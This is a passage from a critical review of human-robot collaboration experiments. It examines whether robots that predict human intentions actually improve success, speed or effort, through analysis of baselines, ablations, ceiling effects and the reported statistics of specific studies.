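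Questionnaires can also miss differences that other measures detect. Sixteen people worked with two versions of Xu and colleagues' robot, and questionnaires on workload, usability and fluency showed no significant differences between them. One version was significantly faster, and 11 of the 16 people preferred it. The faster version also bumped people's hands eight times, compared with once for the other, but in interviews nobody mentioned the bumps as a source of discomfort.

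### Prediction accuracy

Many studies test intention models only on recordings of people, not in a shared task, and measure how far the forecast was from what the person did next. A common measure is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of the body's joints. Liu and colleagues' network has an error of about 100 millimetres when forecasting one second ahead. That may be harmless if the arm is at the other end of the table, but it could be enough to confuse two neighbouring parts.

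An accurate forecast helps the team only if it improves what the robot does. In Kedia and colleagues' handovers, the forecast with the lower average error was less useful. They argue that a forecast needs to be accurate only about whatever would change the robot's plan. Recordings also don't show how the person would respond to the robot, for example by flinching when it moves too early.

Zhao and colleagues measured forecasts and robot behaviour in the same experiment. A robot arm fetched computer parts while a person, told to ignore the robot, moved their right hand through its workspace in one of four set patterns. The experiment compared four ways of predicting the wrist's path with a robot that responded only to the current position. Two of the prediction methods kept adjusting to the person during the trial. Each version had 80 trials. Efficiency measures how close the arm stayed to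 its target, and a score of 1 means as close as when nobody was in the way.

| Version | Prediction error | Average distance from person | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, fixed | 0.47 m | 0.92 m | 0.35 |
| Neural network, fixed | 0.23 m | 0.55 m | 0.40 |
| Linear model, adjusting | 0.14 m | 0.56 m | 0.57 |
| Neural network, adjusting | 0.12 m | 0.56 m | 0.55 |
| No prediction | – | 0.26 m | 0.66 |

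The least accurate forecast scored best on "safety" because its errors made the arm overcautious, which kept it away from both the person and its own work. Among the other three forecasts, halving the error made no real difference to the arm's distance from the person but raised efficiency considerably. The most accurate forecast scored slightly lower on efficiency than the second most accurate.

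The adjusting models' efficiency, at 0.57 and 0.55, was clearly below the 0.66 of the robot without prediction, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models brought efficiency back to that level. Prediction seems to have increased distance but reduced efficiency. Because the person was ignoring the robot, the experiment can't show whether prediction would have helped the two do a shared job better.

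### Ceiling effects

A real improvement may not show up in the success rate if the baseline, the version used for comparison, already succeeds almost every time. This is called a ceiling effect. For example, a baseline that succeeds in 98 percent of trials leaves room for a gain of only two percentage points. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's carrying trials, the baseline without any prediction never failed, so no intention model could have had a higher success rate.

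*Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar case. Twelve people each worked with a robot to find objects, and 96 percent of the 75 searches succeeded. The share of appropriate responses from the robot rose significantly, from 86.6 percent in each person's first three trials to 95.1 percent in the later ones. Neither the success rate nor the number of turns per search changed significantly. People can probably recover from most wrong responses, but with only three failed searches, the success rate had little room to rise anyway.

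Two robots that both get the top score on a test may still differ in ability. For example, both may manage every wide corner in the laboratory but differ sharply on the narrow ones in a real stairwell. Rating scales have the same problem, because someone who gives the first robot seven out of seven has no way to rate the second one higher.

Experimenters can avoid the ceiling on success rate by measuring something with no practical upper limit, such as time or interaction work, but any gain they find is then in speed or effort. They can instead make the task harder until the baseline fails regularly, which leaves room for an intention model to raise the success rate. How much that gain matters in ordinary work then depends on how often such difficult situations occur.

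## Which comparison shows that the intention model made the difference?

Success rates, completion times and force readings depend on the person, the arm and the cameras as well as the intention model. To credit a result to the intention model, an experimenter has to compare the robot with an otherwise identical one without the model. Few studies do this, and some don't compare robots at all.

### A success rate on its own

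In the object-finding task of *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, software used each person's speech and pointing to estimate what they wanted. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) then chose what the robot would say or do. With this system, 96 percent of searches succeeded, but all 12 adults worked with it, so the user study itself had no comparison.

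*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the same study at greater length. A search counted as a success if the robot found the object in fewer than 15 turns, and the only kinds of hiding place were a drawer, a shelf and a cabinet. A robot that ignored the person's hints and checked each place in order might also have found most of the objects in time. Nobody tested such a robot, so we can't tell from the 96 percent success rate how much the intention estimate contributed.

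The study does compare its result with that of an earlier robot, which used a policy the team wrote by hand. According to Mehri Shervedani, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interaction of Robots Assisting Older Adults*, that robot succeeded in 85.7 percent of 28 trials with seven other people. But besides changing the policy, the team added a dictionary of similar-sounding words to catch speech recognition errors and recalibrated the camera, which cut pointing errors from 28.9 to 13.6 percent. They also made the robot stop once it had found the object. The earlier study counted a trial as failed if the robot carried on after that point, so the robot may have found the object in some of its four failed trials.

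Feeding the older system the 469 human inputs recorded in the new study gives a fairer comparison. The older system gave 48 inappropriate responses, compared with 46 from the new one. This replay can't show how people would have reacted to the older system's answers, but it suggests that the learned policy is about as good as the handwritten one.

*Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports a statistically significant rise in the success rate (p = 0.010). To calculate this p-value, the team had to assume how the older results were spread across people, and they advise caution. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for 72 successes in 75 trials against 24 in 28. That would not usually count as significant, even though the test treats every trial as independent, which favors a significant result.

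A study of a single robot can also use people as a reference. Rysbek and colleagues had ten people each carry a tray with their robot 24 times, following the procedure of an earlier study of human pairs. This lets readers judge how close the robot comes to a human partner, but not which part of its controller is responsible for the result.

### Who works with which robot

When different people test each version of the robot, one group may be more skilled or patient. A within-participant design avoids this by having every person try every version. But people improve with practice. If they get five seconds faster each time they switch versions, the last of three versions has a ten-second advantage over the first. Experimenters therefore randomise the order so that practice helps each version about equally.

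*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) used this design for an on-screen game in which a person and a virtual robot collected diamonds without colliding. Each person played four 45-second games with each of three robots, called naive, reactive and proactive. People hesitated significantly less before choosing a diamond with the proactive robot than with the reactive one, and they performed better. But they performed best with the naive robot, so a comparison of only the other two would have made the proactive robot look like the best choice.

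Separate groups are sometimes the better choice, for example when experience with one version would change how people treat the next. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) divided 87 people playing an online soup-making game into three groups, which had an intention predictor, random predictions or no predictions. The predictions were about the computer-controlled partner, not the person, but a random-prediction group would also be useful in tests of physical robots. It would show whether a robot saves time or seems attentive just because it moves early, even if its guesses are worthless.

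### Taking out one part

An ablation compares a system with and without one component, keeping everything else the same. Yang and Mavrogiannis's carrying robot is well suited to this because its controller adds a predicted velocity to the velocity that comes from the person's push, so an experimenter can remove the prediction and keep the compliant control.

*Robustifying Long-term Human-Robot Collaboration through an Intent- and Progress-Aware Framework* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an ablation on a real robot arm that helped ten people build a toy car. The arm handed over tubes, turned the base and lifted the body. With prediction on, the robot chose its help based on the assembly's progress and what the person was doing or saying, while with prediction off it followed a fixed sequence. The team tested both settings with a camera, with speech recognition and with the two together,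 in 720 trials. The success rates below are averages over the three stages of the build.

| What the robot could sense | Prediction off | Prediction on | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 59.8% | 63.2% | +3.4 |
| Speech only | 81.4% | 78.5% | −2.9 |
| Camera and speech | 77.6% | 91.8% | +14.2 |

Prediction clearly raised the success rate only when the robot used both vision and speech. One likely reason is that a person reaching for a connector may want either a short tube or a long one. The camera images don't show which, but the person can say "long" if the robot guesses wrong. An ablation with the camera alone would have suggested that prediction helped very little.

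This ablation also removes only part of the intention model, because with prediction off, the camera could still detect what the person was reaching for. The fixed sequence is a weak baseline in the middle of the build, where people could choose between several valid orders. Each stage had 40 trials per version, so the share of completed trials could only be a multiple of 2.5 percent. The published scores for the stages aren't, which suggests that partly finished tasks earned some credit.

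### Four robots and one set of connectors

In Huang and colleagues' connector study, the four versions of the robot differed in several ways at once. Ten people each tried every version six times. The autonomous version pressed the connectors together by itself, and the hand-guided version moved only when pushed. The tracking version worked by itself but let the person take over by reaching for its arm. The checking version did the same and also corrected itself when it had misread a reach.

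| | Autonomous | Hand-guided | Tracking | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers which connector the person is working on | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lets the person guide the arm to repair a failure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers when the person wants to guide the arm | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects misread requests for help | No | No | No | Yes |
| Time per trial | 103 s | 64 s | 171 s | 167 s |
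| Assembly failures per trial | 1.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average force from the person | – | 9.4 N | 1.3 N | 1.0 N |
| Energy from the person | – | 31.8 J | 13.4 J | 8.9 J |
| Perceived safety (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The drop from 1.84 failures to none does not show that intention tracking made the difference, because the autonomous robot was already tracking which connector the person was working on. It had only one attempt at each connector, so it could not recover from a failure. With four connectors per trial, 1.84 failures means 46 percent were left unassembled. The experimenters also partly determined the failure rate by adding small random errors to the position where the robot pressed.

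The robots with full intention tracking seem to have pressed no more accurately than the others. People had to guide the arm to repair a failure 1.61 times per trial with the tracking robot and 1.74 times with the checking robot, close to the autonomous robot's 1.84 failures. The failures disappeared because people could repair them, and a person could have asked for a repair by pressing a button instead.

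The hand-guided robot had no intention model, yet it had no failures. People pushed it with seven times as much average force as they used with the tracking robot and put in more than twice the energy. This advantage for the tracking robot is real, but much of it must come from the arm doing most of the work by itself. To find out what inferring the request adds, Huang and colleagues would have needed a fifth robot, identical to the tracking robot except that the person presses a button to take over.

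The completion times are hard to compare. The autonomous robot took less time than the tracking robot partly because it left failed connectors as they were. The hand-guided robot could move faster because the low speed limit applied only when the arm moved by itself. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022), which reports an earlier pilot with five people, notes that its hand-guided time is not a fair comparison for this reason.

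In the pilot, the robot with intention tracking was faster than the autonomous one, the opposite of the later result. People working with the pilot's autonomous robot spent time repositioning the parts to prevent failures, an average of 4.6 times per trial, and still had an average of 1.2 failures. How people compensated for the autonomous robot's weaknesses may therefore have determined which robot looked faster.

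### What the check added

The tracking and checking robots are the only two in the study that differ in just one component. Both move towards a person's hand when they infer that the person is reaching for the robot's arm, but only the checking robot turns back if the hand is actually going to a connector or the supply of parts. Half the participants used the tracking robot first, and the other half started with the checking robot.

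Neither robot had any assembly failures, so the check could not improve the success rate. The energy the person spent fell from 13.4 to 8.9 joules. In trials where the robot misread at least one reach, it fell from 20.5 to 9.3 joules, and the time fell from 202 to 178 seconds. Huang and colleagues give no significance tests for these measurements, which varied a lot. In the questionnaire, people reported less physical fatigue with the checking robot (1.9 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and rated it higher for understanding when they wanted to interact (4.7, compared with 3.7). Both differences in ratings were statistically significant.

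The check is a reasonable explanation for these differences. But both robots tracked intention, so the comparison can't show whether intention tracking itself is worthwhile.

Comparisons with the autonomous and hand-guided robots are also less well controlled. The team describes randomising the order only for the tracking and checking robots, and one participant compared a later robot with "the previous two", meaning the autonomous and hand-guided ones. If everyone used those two first, people had already practised for 12 trials before they used a robot with full intention tracking. The team also excluded four trials in which people didn't follow the procedure, all of them with the tracking or checking robot. Excluding four of 240 trials would barely change an average, but it matters more when the main result is zero failures.

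People felt less safe with the two robots that inferred requests for help than with the hand-guided robot, although the difference was statistically significant only for the tracking robot. One participant felt fairly safe with the hand-guided robot "because the robot wasn't moving on its own". The tracking robot could switch from avoiding someone's hand to moving towards it, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this more complex behaviour lowered the ratings. The check may have helped a little by correcting mistaken approaches, but the hand-guided robot couldn't make that mistake because it never approached people on its own.

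### A baseline that reacts without predicting

*Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Felip, Gonzalez-Aguirre and Nachman, 2022) used a baseline much closer to its full system. A person and a robot arm packed 16 cubes into a shared box. The baseline robot made no predictions and reached as soon as the person's hand started to withdraw.

The full system estimates where on the table the person is reaching. It starts with a rough estimate that favours places near the person, places they are looking at and places with a cube. For each of 9,100 points on the table, it then generates the path a hand would probably take to get there and compares it with the person's movement so far. It keeps the points whose paths match closely as likely targets. This method is called approximate Bayesian computation, and it uses simulated examples in place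 of a formula for the likelihood. A physics simulation needed about 150 milliseconds per path, which was too slow for thousands of paths, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate it that covers all 9,100 points in 10 milliseconds.

With these estimates, the robot can start while the person is still reaching. It picks a cube well away from the person's likely targets, grasps it and waits for the person's hand to leave the box before carrying it over. Felip and colleagues completed ten runs with each method.

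| | Person alone | Robot that reacts | Robot that predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pack 16 cubes | 57.1 s | 40.7 s | 36.5 s |
| Human idle time | – | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Robot idle time | – | 1.1 s | 0.6 s |
| Functional delay | – | −0.9 s | −2.9 s |

The predicting robot saved 20.6 seconds compared with a person working alone. The reacting robot saved 16.4 seconds by the same comparison, so prediction accounts for only about a fifth of the predicting robot's saving. If Felip and colleagues had compared the predicting robot only with a person working alone, prediction would have seemed to save about five times as much time as it did.

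Even the remaining 4.2 seconds are uncertain. The study gives no significance test, but if its ± figures are standard deviations, a t-test on the completion times gives a p-value of about 0.09. The change in functional delay is much larger than the variation between runs, so the robot did start earlier. The study reports no success rate. It also doesn't state how many people took part, so the ten runs may reflect one person's habits.

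A robot could also start early without predicting where the person will reach. The person and the robot worked from opposite ends of the table, so a robot that always took the cube nearest its own end might have avoided most conflicts. Testing that rule would show whether the robot saves time by predicting the person's reach or only by not waiting.

### Giving the robot the right answer

Another useful comparison is with a robot that is told the person's true intention. Its performance is an estimated upper bound on what an intention model could achieve with the same planner.

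Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this online with 196 people and virtual robots. Each person clicked on a task, and their avatar travelled to it while the robot headed for another. For half the participants, the software told the robot which task the person had clicked. For the other half, the robot had to infer the task from the avatar's path, which the experimenters had curved to sometimes mislead it. Everyone also worked with a reactive robot that changed its plan only after the avatar had arrived.

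The robot that was given the goal finished each round an average of 0.69 seconds faster than the reactive robot. The robot that inferred the goal was 0.47 seconds faster than the reactive robot, although its estimate was wrong about 27 percent of the time. It still achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain, perhaps because it could revise its plan as the avatar moved. In this game, a better intention model could have saved at most about 0.22 seconds more per round.

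Of the tasks that either partner could do alone, the robot that inferred goals completed slightly more than the robot that knew the true goal. Liu and colleagues suspect that the inferring robot's wrong guesses sometimes sent it to a task it would otherwise have left to the person.

What the all-knowing robot knows also matters. In *Demonstrating HumanTHOR* (2024), people did simulated tasks that involved finding and handling objects. They succeeded 63.8 percent of the time on their own, 72.9 percent with a simple robot and 91.4 percent with a robot that knew where every object was. The large gap between the two robots shows the value of knowing where objects are, rather than what the person intends.

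Experimenters could run the same kind of test on a physical task by giving each person a goal and telling the robot what it is. Rysbek and colleagues assigned each person a destination for the tray before every carry but didn't tell the robot. Extra trials in which the robot also knew the destination would have shown how much of the remaining difficulty came from guessing it. The rest would have come from other causes, such as the robot's control of the tray or a disagreement about where to put it.

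## Does predicting the person help when both work side by side?

In the main side-by-side experiments, robots that took the person's behaviour into account usually saved some time or kept further from the person. But many of these robots did something easier than prediction. They used advance knowledge of the person's next task, records of earlier movements, or the person's current position.

### Knowing the next task

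Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning*, compared two robots on a shared task. The baseline robot always took the shortest path to its target, while the adaptive robot planned its path around the space the person would need. With the adaptive robot, people finished 5.57 percent faster and felt safer and more comfortable. The person and robot moved simultaneously 19.9 percent more and stayed 15.1 percent further apart. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3 percent and the person's by 2.96 percent.

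The adaptive robot planned from knowledge of the person's next task, so it didn't have to predict it. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) also describes the robot as having "prior knowledge" of people's behaviour, and Shah co-wrote both papers. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of a robot that knows the next task than of one that uses an intention model to predict it. A robot that had to predict the task would probably gain less.

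### Remembering where people work

People who repeat a task tend to reach through the same space each time, much as aircraft keep to flight lanes. Hayne, Luo and Berenson, in *Considering Avoidance and Consistency in Motion Planning for Human-Robot Manipulation*, relied on this habit instead of predicting each reach. Their software divides the workspace into small cubes and counts how often the person's body has been in each one. A cube with a count of H gets the cost

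log(H + 1) / log(H_max + 1)

where H_max is the highest count anywhere. The logarithm is there because someone who stands still for a while runs up very high counts in a few cubes. If the highest count is 1,000, a cube that a quick reach has crossed ten times would cost only 0.01 on a proportional scale, but it costs 0.35 on this one. The software multiplies the cost by a number that rises from 0 far outside the person's usual space to 1 deep inside it, then looks for a robot path with a low total.

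Hayne and colleagues first tested the planner in simulation with recorded movements, then ran a study with 11 live participants. Each person carried two ping-pong balls on shallow holders to targets near a PR2 research robot while the robot reached towards the person's side. A run succeeded if both holders ended up in the right place and neither ball rolled off. The task used balls to slow people down, because at their natural speed they could have dodged the arm.

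Each participant did 20 runs with each of three robots. The baseline robot took the same direct path every time. The second avoided the space the person usually occupied. The third did too, and also favoured its own earlier paths so that people could get used to them.

| | Same direct path | Avoids the person's space | Avoids it and repeats its own paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85.9% | 93.2% | 95.9% |
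| Failed runs out of 220 | 31 | 15 | 9 |
| Standard deviation between people | 14 points | 8 points | 7 points |
| Time per run | 6.94 s | 6.62 s | 6.71 s |
| Planning before each run | 0.004 s | 6.8 s | 15.4 s |

Hayne and colleagues report no significance tests, but a fall from 31 failures to 9 is large. The difference between 15 and 9 failures is too small to show that repeating earlier paths helped.

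Success also depended less on who was working with the robot. The standard deviation in success rate between people was 14 points with the baseline robot and 7 with the best robot. With 20 runs per person, chance alone would produce about 8 points at the baseline's success rate and about 4 at the best robot's. The baseline's larger spread suggests that some people had much more trouble with it than others. The smaller spread with the best robot is direct evidence of better reliability, which few studies offer, although it comes from only 11 people.

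The time per run excludes planning, which took the most successful robot more than twice as long as carrying out the task. With planning included, its runs would have taken about 22 seconds instead of 7. A faster computer would reduce the delay, but for the robot as tested, greater success came with a long planning delay.

*Considering Human Behavior in Motion Planning for Smooth Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhao and Pan, 2018) used the same kind of map for a different task. Eight people threaded a short or long string through a small component while a robot arm carried an object past them. A trial failed if the robot blocked the person. Of the three planners tested, the baseline ignored the person, and the other two used maps that Zhao and Pan made from recordings of people doing the task. One avoided the mapped area, and the other also kept some distance from its edge. Each person did ten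 trials per string with each planner.

| | Ignores the person | Avoids their space | Avoids it and keeps extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, short string | 75% | 95% | 94% |
| Success, long string | 44% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Duration of the robot's movement | 2.5 s | 3.1 s | 4.0 s |
| People's preference (out of 5) | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The gain on the long string is the largest rise in success in any of these side-by-side experiments, but also the least surprising. The baseline robot moved straight through the area where the person was working, and Zhao and Pan counted being in the way as failure. The arm followed a path computed in advance and didn't react to the person during the trial. An engineer could probably have achieved much of the same gain by drawing a no-go zone around the string by hand. At least one of the published figures is also wrong, because eight scores averaging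 94 percent can't have a standard deviation of 21 points, as reported for the extra-distance planner on the short string.

The extra distance made the robot's path longer and slower without improving success, and people preferred the planner that only stayed out of their working area.

### Learning one person's habits

Sometimes a robot has to choose an action before the person shows what they will do. In Cuellar and colleagues' study, 32 people each worked with a robot arm to paint a workpiece. The person opened a vise and then secured the piece, while the robot transferred paint from a left and a right tray into a mixing bowl. A person who secures the piece with their left hand gets in the way of the arm when it is working at the left tray. The robot has already chosen its first tray by the time it can detect which hand the person is using.

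The software estimates how close each path would bring the robot to the person and how long that person takes for each step, and it updates both estimates after every round. After a few rounds with a left-handed worker, the robot can go to the left tray first, while the worker is still busy with the vise. If the paint has to go into the bowl in the opposite order, the robot can instead take a longer route around the worker. A weight in the planner determines how much time the robot will give up to keep its distance. With a very high weight, the robot at first waits until the worker has secured the piece, then stops waiting once it has learned which hand they use.

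Each participant did seven rounds with each of four versions of the robot, which learned both movements and timing, only movements, only timing, or neither. This comparison is much better controlled than one with a robot that ignores people altogether. Cuellar and colleagues compared the first round with the average of the last three. Learning movements significantly reduced the planner's penalty for closeness, and learning timing significantly reduced its penalty for time. People also ranked the versions that learned movements higher and felt that those versions got in the way less.

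These costs can't be compared directly with the percentages in the other studies, and Cuellar and colleagues report no success rate. They also trained people beforehand to use a particular hand and to brush either quickly or slowly, continuing until their performance was consistent. The people therefore had the stable habits that the robot's software assumes. They acknowledge that tiredness or reactions to the robot could change how people behave.

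Learning both movements and timing didn't always help, even when the simulated people were perfectly stable. In a simulated fetching game with four types of player, the version that learned both found better plans than the movement-only version for three types and better plans than the timing-only version for two.

### Planning around where the person is now

A robot often has to slow down near a person, so its shortest path may not be its fastest. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, describe a planner that takes these slowdowns into account in advance. It multiplies the normal time for each stretch of the path by a delay factor λ (lambda), which is 1 at full speed and 2 if the robot has to halve its speed. If the person's position is uncertain, the planner uses the average factor. Suppose there is a 30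 percent chance that the person will be close enough to triple the robot's time:

λ = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6

A direct path that normally takes 2 seconds then has an expected time of 3.2 seconds, so a 3-second detour well away from the person is the better choice.

Faroni and colleagues tested a simplified version that considers the person only when choosing where each movement ends. Ten people assembled mechanical parts while a robot arm moved 16 objects from a table into two boxes. Each person worked once with this planner and once with a shortest-path planner, in random order and without knowing which was which. With both planners, the robot slowed down when the person was near.

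| | Shortest path | Allows for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's time | 166 s | 135 s |
| Person's time | 115 s | 109 s |
| Average speed, as a share of planned speed | 79% | 91% |
| Average distance from the person | 0.96 m | 1.07 m |

The robot finished 19 percent sooner, but the 6-second difference in the person's time was not significant. Much of the robot's time saving probably came from being able to choose the order of the objects and leave those near the person until later.

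That result is useful, but the robot made only a minimal forecast. It assumed that the person would stay at the average of their positions over the last second. In Kedia and colleagues' handovers, following the hand's current position was the baseline for evaluating forecasts. Faroni and colleagues' experiment therefore supports planning around people, but it provides little evidence on whether predicting what they will do helps.

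A simulation in the same study comes closer to testing prediction. It compared a planner that assumed one fixed position for the person with one that accounted for all the places the person might be. The simulated arm found a path and completed it without a safety stop in 86 percent of runs with the fixed position and 93 percent with the range of positions. Average times were almost the same. However, the simulated person moved according to the same probabilities that the planner used. A forecast of a real person would be less accurate, so the gain would probably be smaller.

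### Guessing the goal during the task

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested robots that had to infer what the person was doing. A person tied ribbons around four gift boxes while a robot called HERB stamped them, but the two couldn't easily work on the same box at once.

The study compared three robots. The fixed robot stamped the boxes in a random order. The committing robot watched the person's hand until it was 50 percent confident of their target, then chose a different box and stopped watching until it had finished. The updating robot considered every box the person might be heading for throughout the task. For each of these boxes, it scored its own possible movements by how well they would suit its job, then averaged each movement's scores, weighted by the probability of each target. If the person's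 hand was moving towards the green and white boxes, the robot could start moving towards the others before it knew which of the two the person wanted. It could also change direction if the person did.

Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people and excluded two who didn't follow the instructions. They left another five out of the distance measurements because of tracking errors. They defined a collision as the person's hand and the robot's coming within 8 centimetres of each other.

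| | Fixed | Committing | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who experienced a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Robot's time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

The updating robot spent 0 percent of the trial in collision, significantly less than the committing robot's 0.44 percent, which is about a quarter of a second. The difference is clearer in the number of people who experienced a collision. Nobody had one with the updating robot, so an exact test for paired results is easy to calculate from the published counts. The p-value is 0.0005 for the comparison with the fixed robot and 0.008 for the committing robot.

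The smallest distance between the hands did not differ significantly among the three robots. This can be consistent with the collision results, because the average smallest distance also depends on the trials in which nobody came close to colliding.

The updating robot took 12 percent longer in total than the committing robot. People waited for it for 0.5 seconds instead of 1.6, but the robot itself needed 18 seconds more. It also generated its movements with a different method, which made it slower. A slower arm gives people more time to move away, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop in collisions came from continually updating the prediction. Javdani and colleagues could have tested this by slowing the committing robot to the same speed.

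People gave lower ratings when they had experienced a collision, but once the analysis accounted for collisions, the type of robot did not significantly affect their ratings. This suggests that people cared more about the robot staying out of their way than about how it did so.

### Making people easier to predict

A team can also rearrange the workspace instead of improving the intention model. The first few centimetres of a reach reveal which of two cubes a person is reaching for if the cubes lie on opposite sides of the table, but if they lie in the same direction, the hand follows almost the same path to either one until the end.

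*Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) describes software that searches for layouts that make a person's target easier to predict. It estimates the path a person would take to each possible target and checks how soon the right target could be predicted. A layout scores well if the right target is far more probable than the next most likely one, and loses points if the prediction is wrong. The software can move objects and add virtual barriers, which people see through an augmented-reality headset and have to reach around.

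Twelve people worked with a robot arm to arrange cubes in two columns. The person reached for a cube first, and the robot picked up a different one once it had predicted the person's choice with enough confidence. Each person used four layouts: cubes sorted by colour and shape, and rearranged cubes, each with and without barriers.

With both changes, the model was significantly more accurate during the first half of a reach than with the sorted cubes. It reached about 90 percent accuracy with half the training data. People's movements also became more alike, with the total variance in their hand positions about 60 percent lower than with the sorted cubes.

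Earlier recognition should let the robot start sooner, but Tung and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and did not report whether the team finished faster or made fewer mistakes. Reaching around barriers could offset some of the time saved, and they did not establish whether complicated layouts are more mentally demanding. A new layout might also help a robot with no intention model by keeping the partners' hands apart. An experimenter would need to test the old and new layouts both with and without the model to separate the layout's effect from the model's.

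### How large the gains are

Only two of these experiments measured success with real people.

| Task | What the robot used | Change in time | Change in distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasota and Shah's shared task | Knowledge of the next task | −6% | +15% | – |
| Carrying ping-pong balls | Where the person had moved before | −3%, without planning | – | 86% → 96% |
| Threading a string | Recordings of people at the task | +25% (robot's movement) | – | 75% → 95% and 44% → 92.5% |
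| Assembly beside a robot | Position over the last second | −19% (robot), no clear change (person) | +11% | – |
| Gift wrapping | Probable target of the reach | +12% | No clear change in the minimum | – |
| Painting | The person's habits | Lower time cost | Lower closeness cost | – |

In the table, the ball-carrying robot is the one that also repeated its own paths, and the threading robot is the one without the extra distance. The gift-wrapping figures compare the updating robot with the fixed one.

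The time savings are modest, and the largest is in the robot's own time. The gains in distance between the person and the robot are averages, such as 11 centimetres at a distance of about a metre in Faroni and colleagues' study. These averages give little information about the moments when the two come close enough to touch.

The gains in success are much larger, but both come from robots that had information about where people usually work and did not estimate what the person would do next. Both baselines also ignored the person completely. Yu and colleagues' toy-car ablation gives more direct evidence that inferring intention can raise success in side-by-side work, although the gain was clear only when the robot could both see and hear the person.

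## Does it help when both carry the same object?

When a person and a robot carry the same object, each can sense through the load what the other is doing. A person who wants to go left pushes left, and a robot with compliant control moves left without any model of the person. An intention model for joint carrying therefore has to improve on a robot that already follows the person. In the best-controlled carrying experiment, prediction made the work faster and easier but did not raise the success rate.

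Following has a price, because a compliant robot moves only while someone is pushing it. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's trials without prediction, the box moved at an average of 0.445 metres per second for 20.1 seconds. At their damping settings, where 10 newtons gives 0.4 metres per second, that took a push of about 11 newtons. The energy needed is roughly

11.1 N × 0.445 m/s × 20.1 s ≈ 100 J

The measured interaction work was 115 joules. An estimate that ignores turns and changes of speed suggests that most of this energy went into dragging the robot along. Lighter damping would have made the compliant robot look better, though a robot that yields too easily can become jittery.

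The robot also can't always tell from a push alone how the person wants to move the object. Someone who pushes one end of a long box sideways may want to shift the whole box or turn it.

### Separating the plan from the human model

Yang and Mavrogiannis trained their model on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a 27-kilogram stretcher-shaped object. The model learned how pairs speed up, slow down and turn as they follow a route.

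The study compared three versions of the robot, all with the same compliant layer. The compliant version only reacts to pushes. The planning version adds motion from a planner hand-designed for quick, smooth progress along the route. The learned version adds the model's forecast instead.

Six people from the research group, none of whom had used the system before, carried a 3.75-kilogram storage box with the robot. Each did 18 trials, with the versions in random order, without knowing which one was active.

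| | Compliant | Planning | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful carries | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Time | 20.1 s | 18.8 s | 17.5 s |
| Average force | 13.4 N | 9.3 N | 8.2 N |
| Interaction work | 115 J | 59 J | 47 J |
| Average acceleration | 0.50 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² |

The learned version reduced interaction work by 68 joules, or 59 percent, compared with the compliant version. The planning version, which contains no model of people, saved 56 joules, so the human model accounts for the other 12, or 18 percent of the saving. Planning and the human model each saved 1.3 seconds.

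The planning and learned versions also received the same fixed route to the goal, so neither had to infer the person's destination. Most of the reduction in effort therefore came from having the route in advance, much as Lasota and Shah's robot benefited from information about the person's next task. The trials did not include a person who wanted to take a different route and had to push against a robot following the forecast one.

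Even the last 12 joules may not all come from the human data. The hand-designed planner favoured rapid progress and kept close to the route, so its plans differed considerably from how human pairs moved. A better-tuned planner might narrow the gap. A robot that assumes the box will keep its current speed and direction might also narrow it, but Yang and Mavrogiannis tested that approach only on recordings. The gap is also smaller than the standard deviation among the six people, which was 13 joules with the planning version and 17 with the learned one.

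The advantage of the learned version was easiest to see in corners, where the compliant robot tended to get stuck and the person had to work it free. When the robot started behind the person instead of ahead, carries took 7 percent less time and average torque was 19 percent lower across the three versions. Yang and Mavrogiannis suggest that people may be less uncertain about what the robot will do when it is behind them.

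Both failed carries ended when the robot's suction gripper lost its hold on a box that had been oscillating. The gripper's soft cups can produce false force readings, and the filter that smooths these readings also delays them. The compliant layer then responds late and makes the box sway. The planning and learned versions can reinforce the sway because they use the box's recent motion to choose their next movement, which creates a second feedback loop that the compliant version doesn't have.

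One lost grip in 36 carries is too few to show that either version fails more often. Still, prediction could plausibly make carrying less reliable through this mechanism, and average acceleration was 67 percent higher with the learned version than with the compliant one. Some of that increase may come from taking corners faster. The human model itself is probably not the cause, since the planning version had the same acceleration and the same kind of failure.

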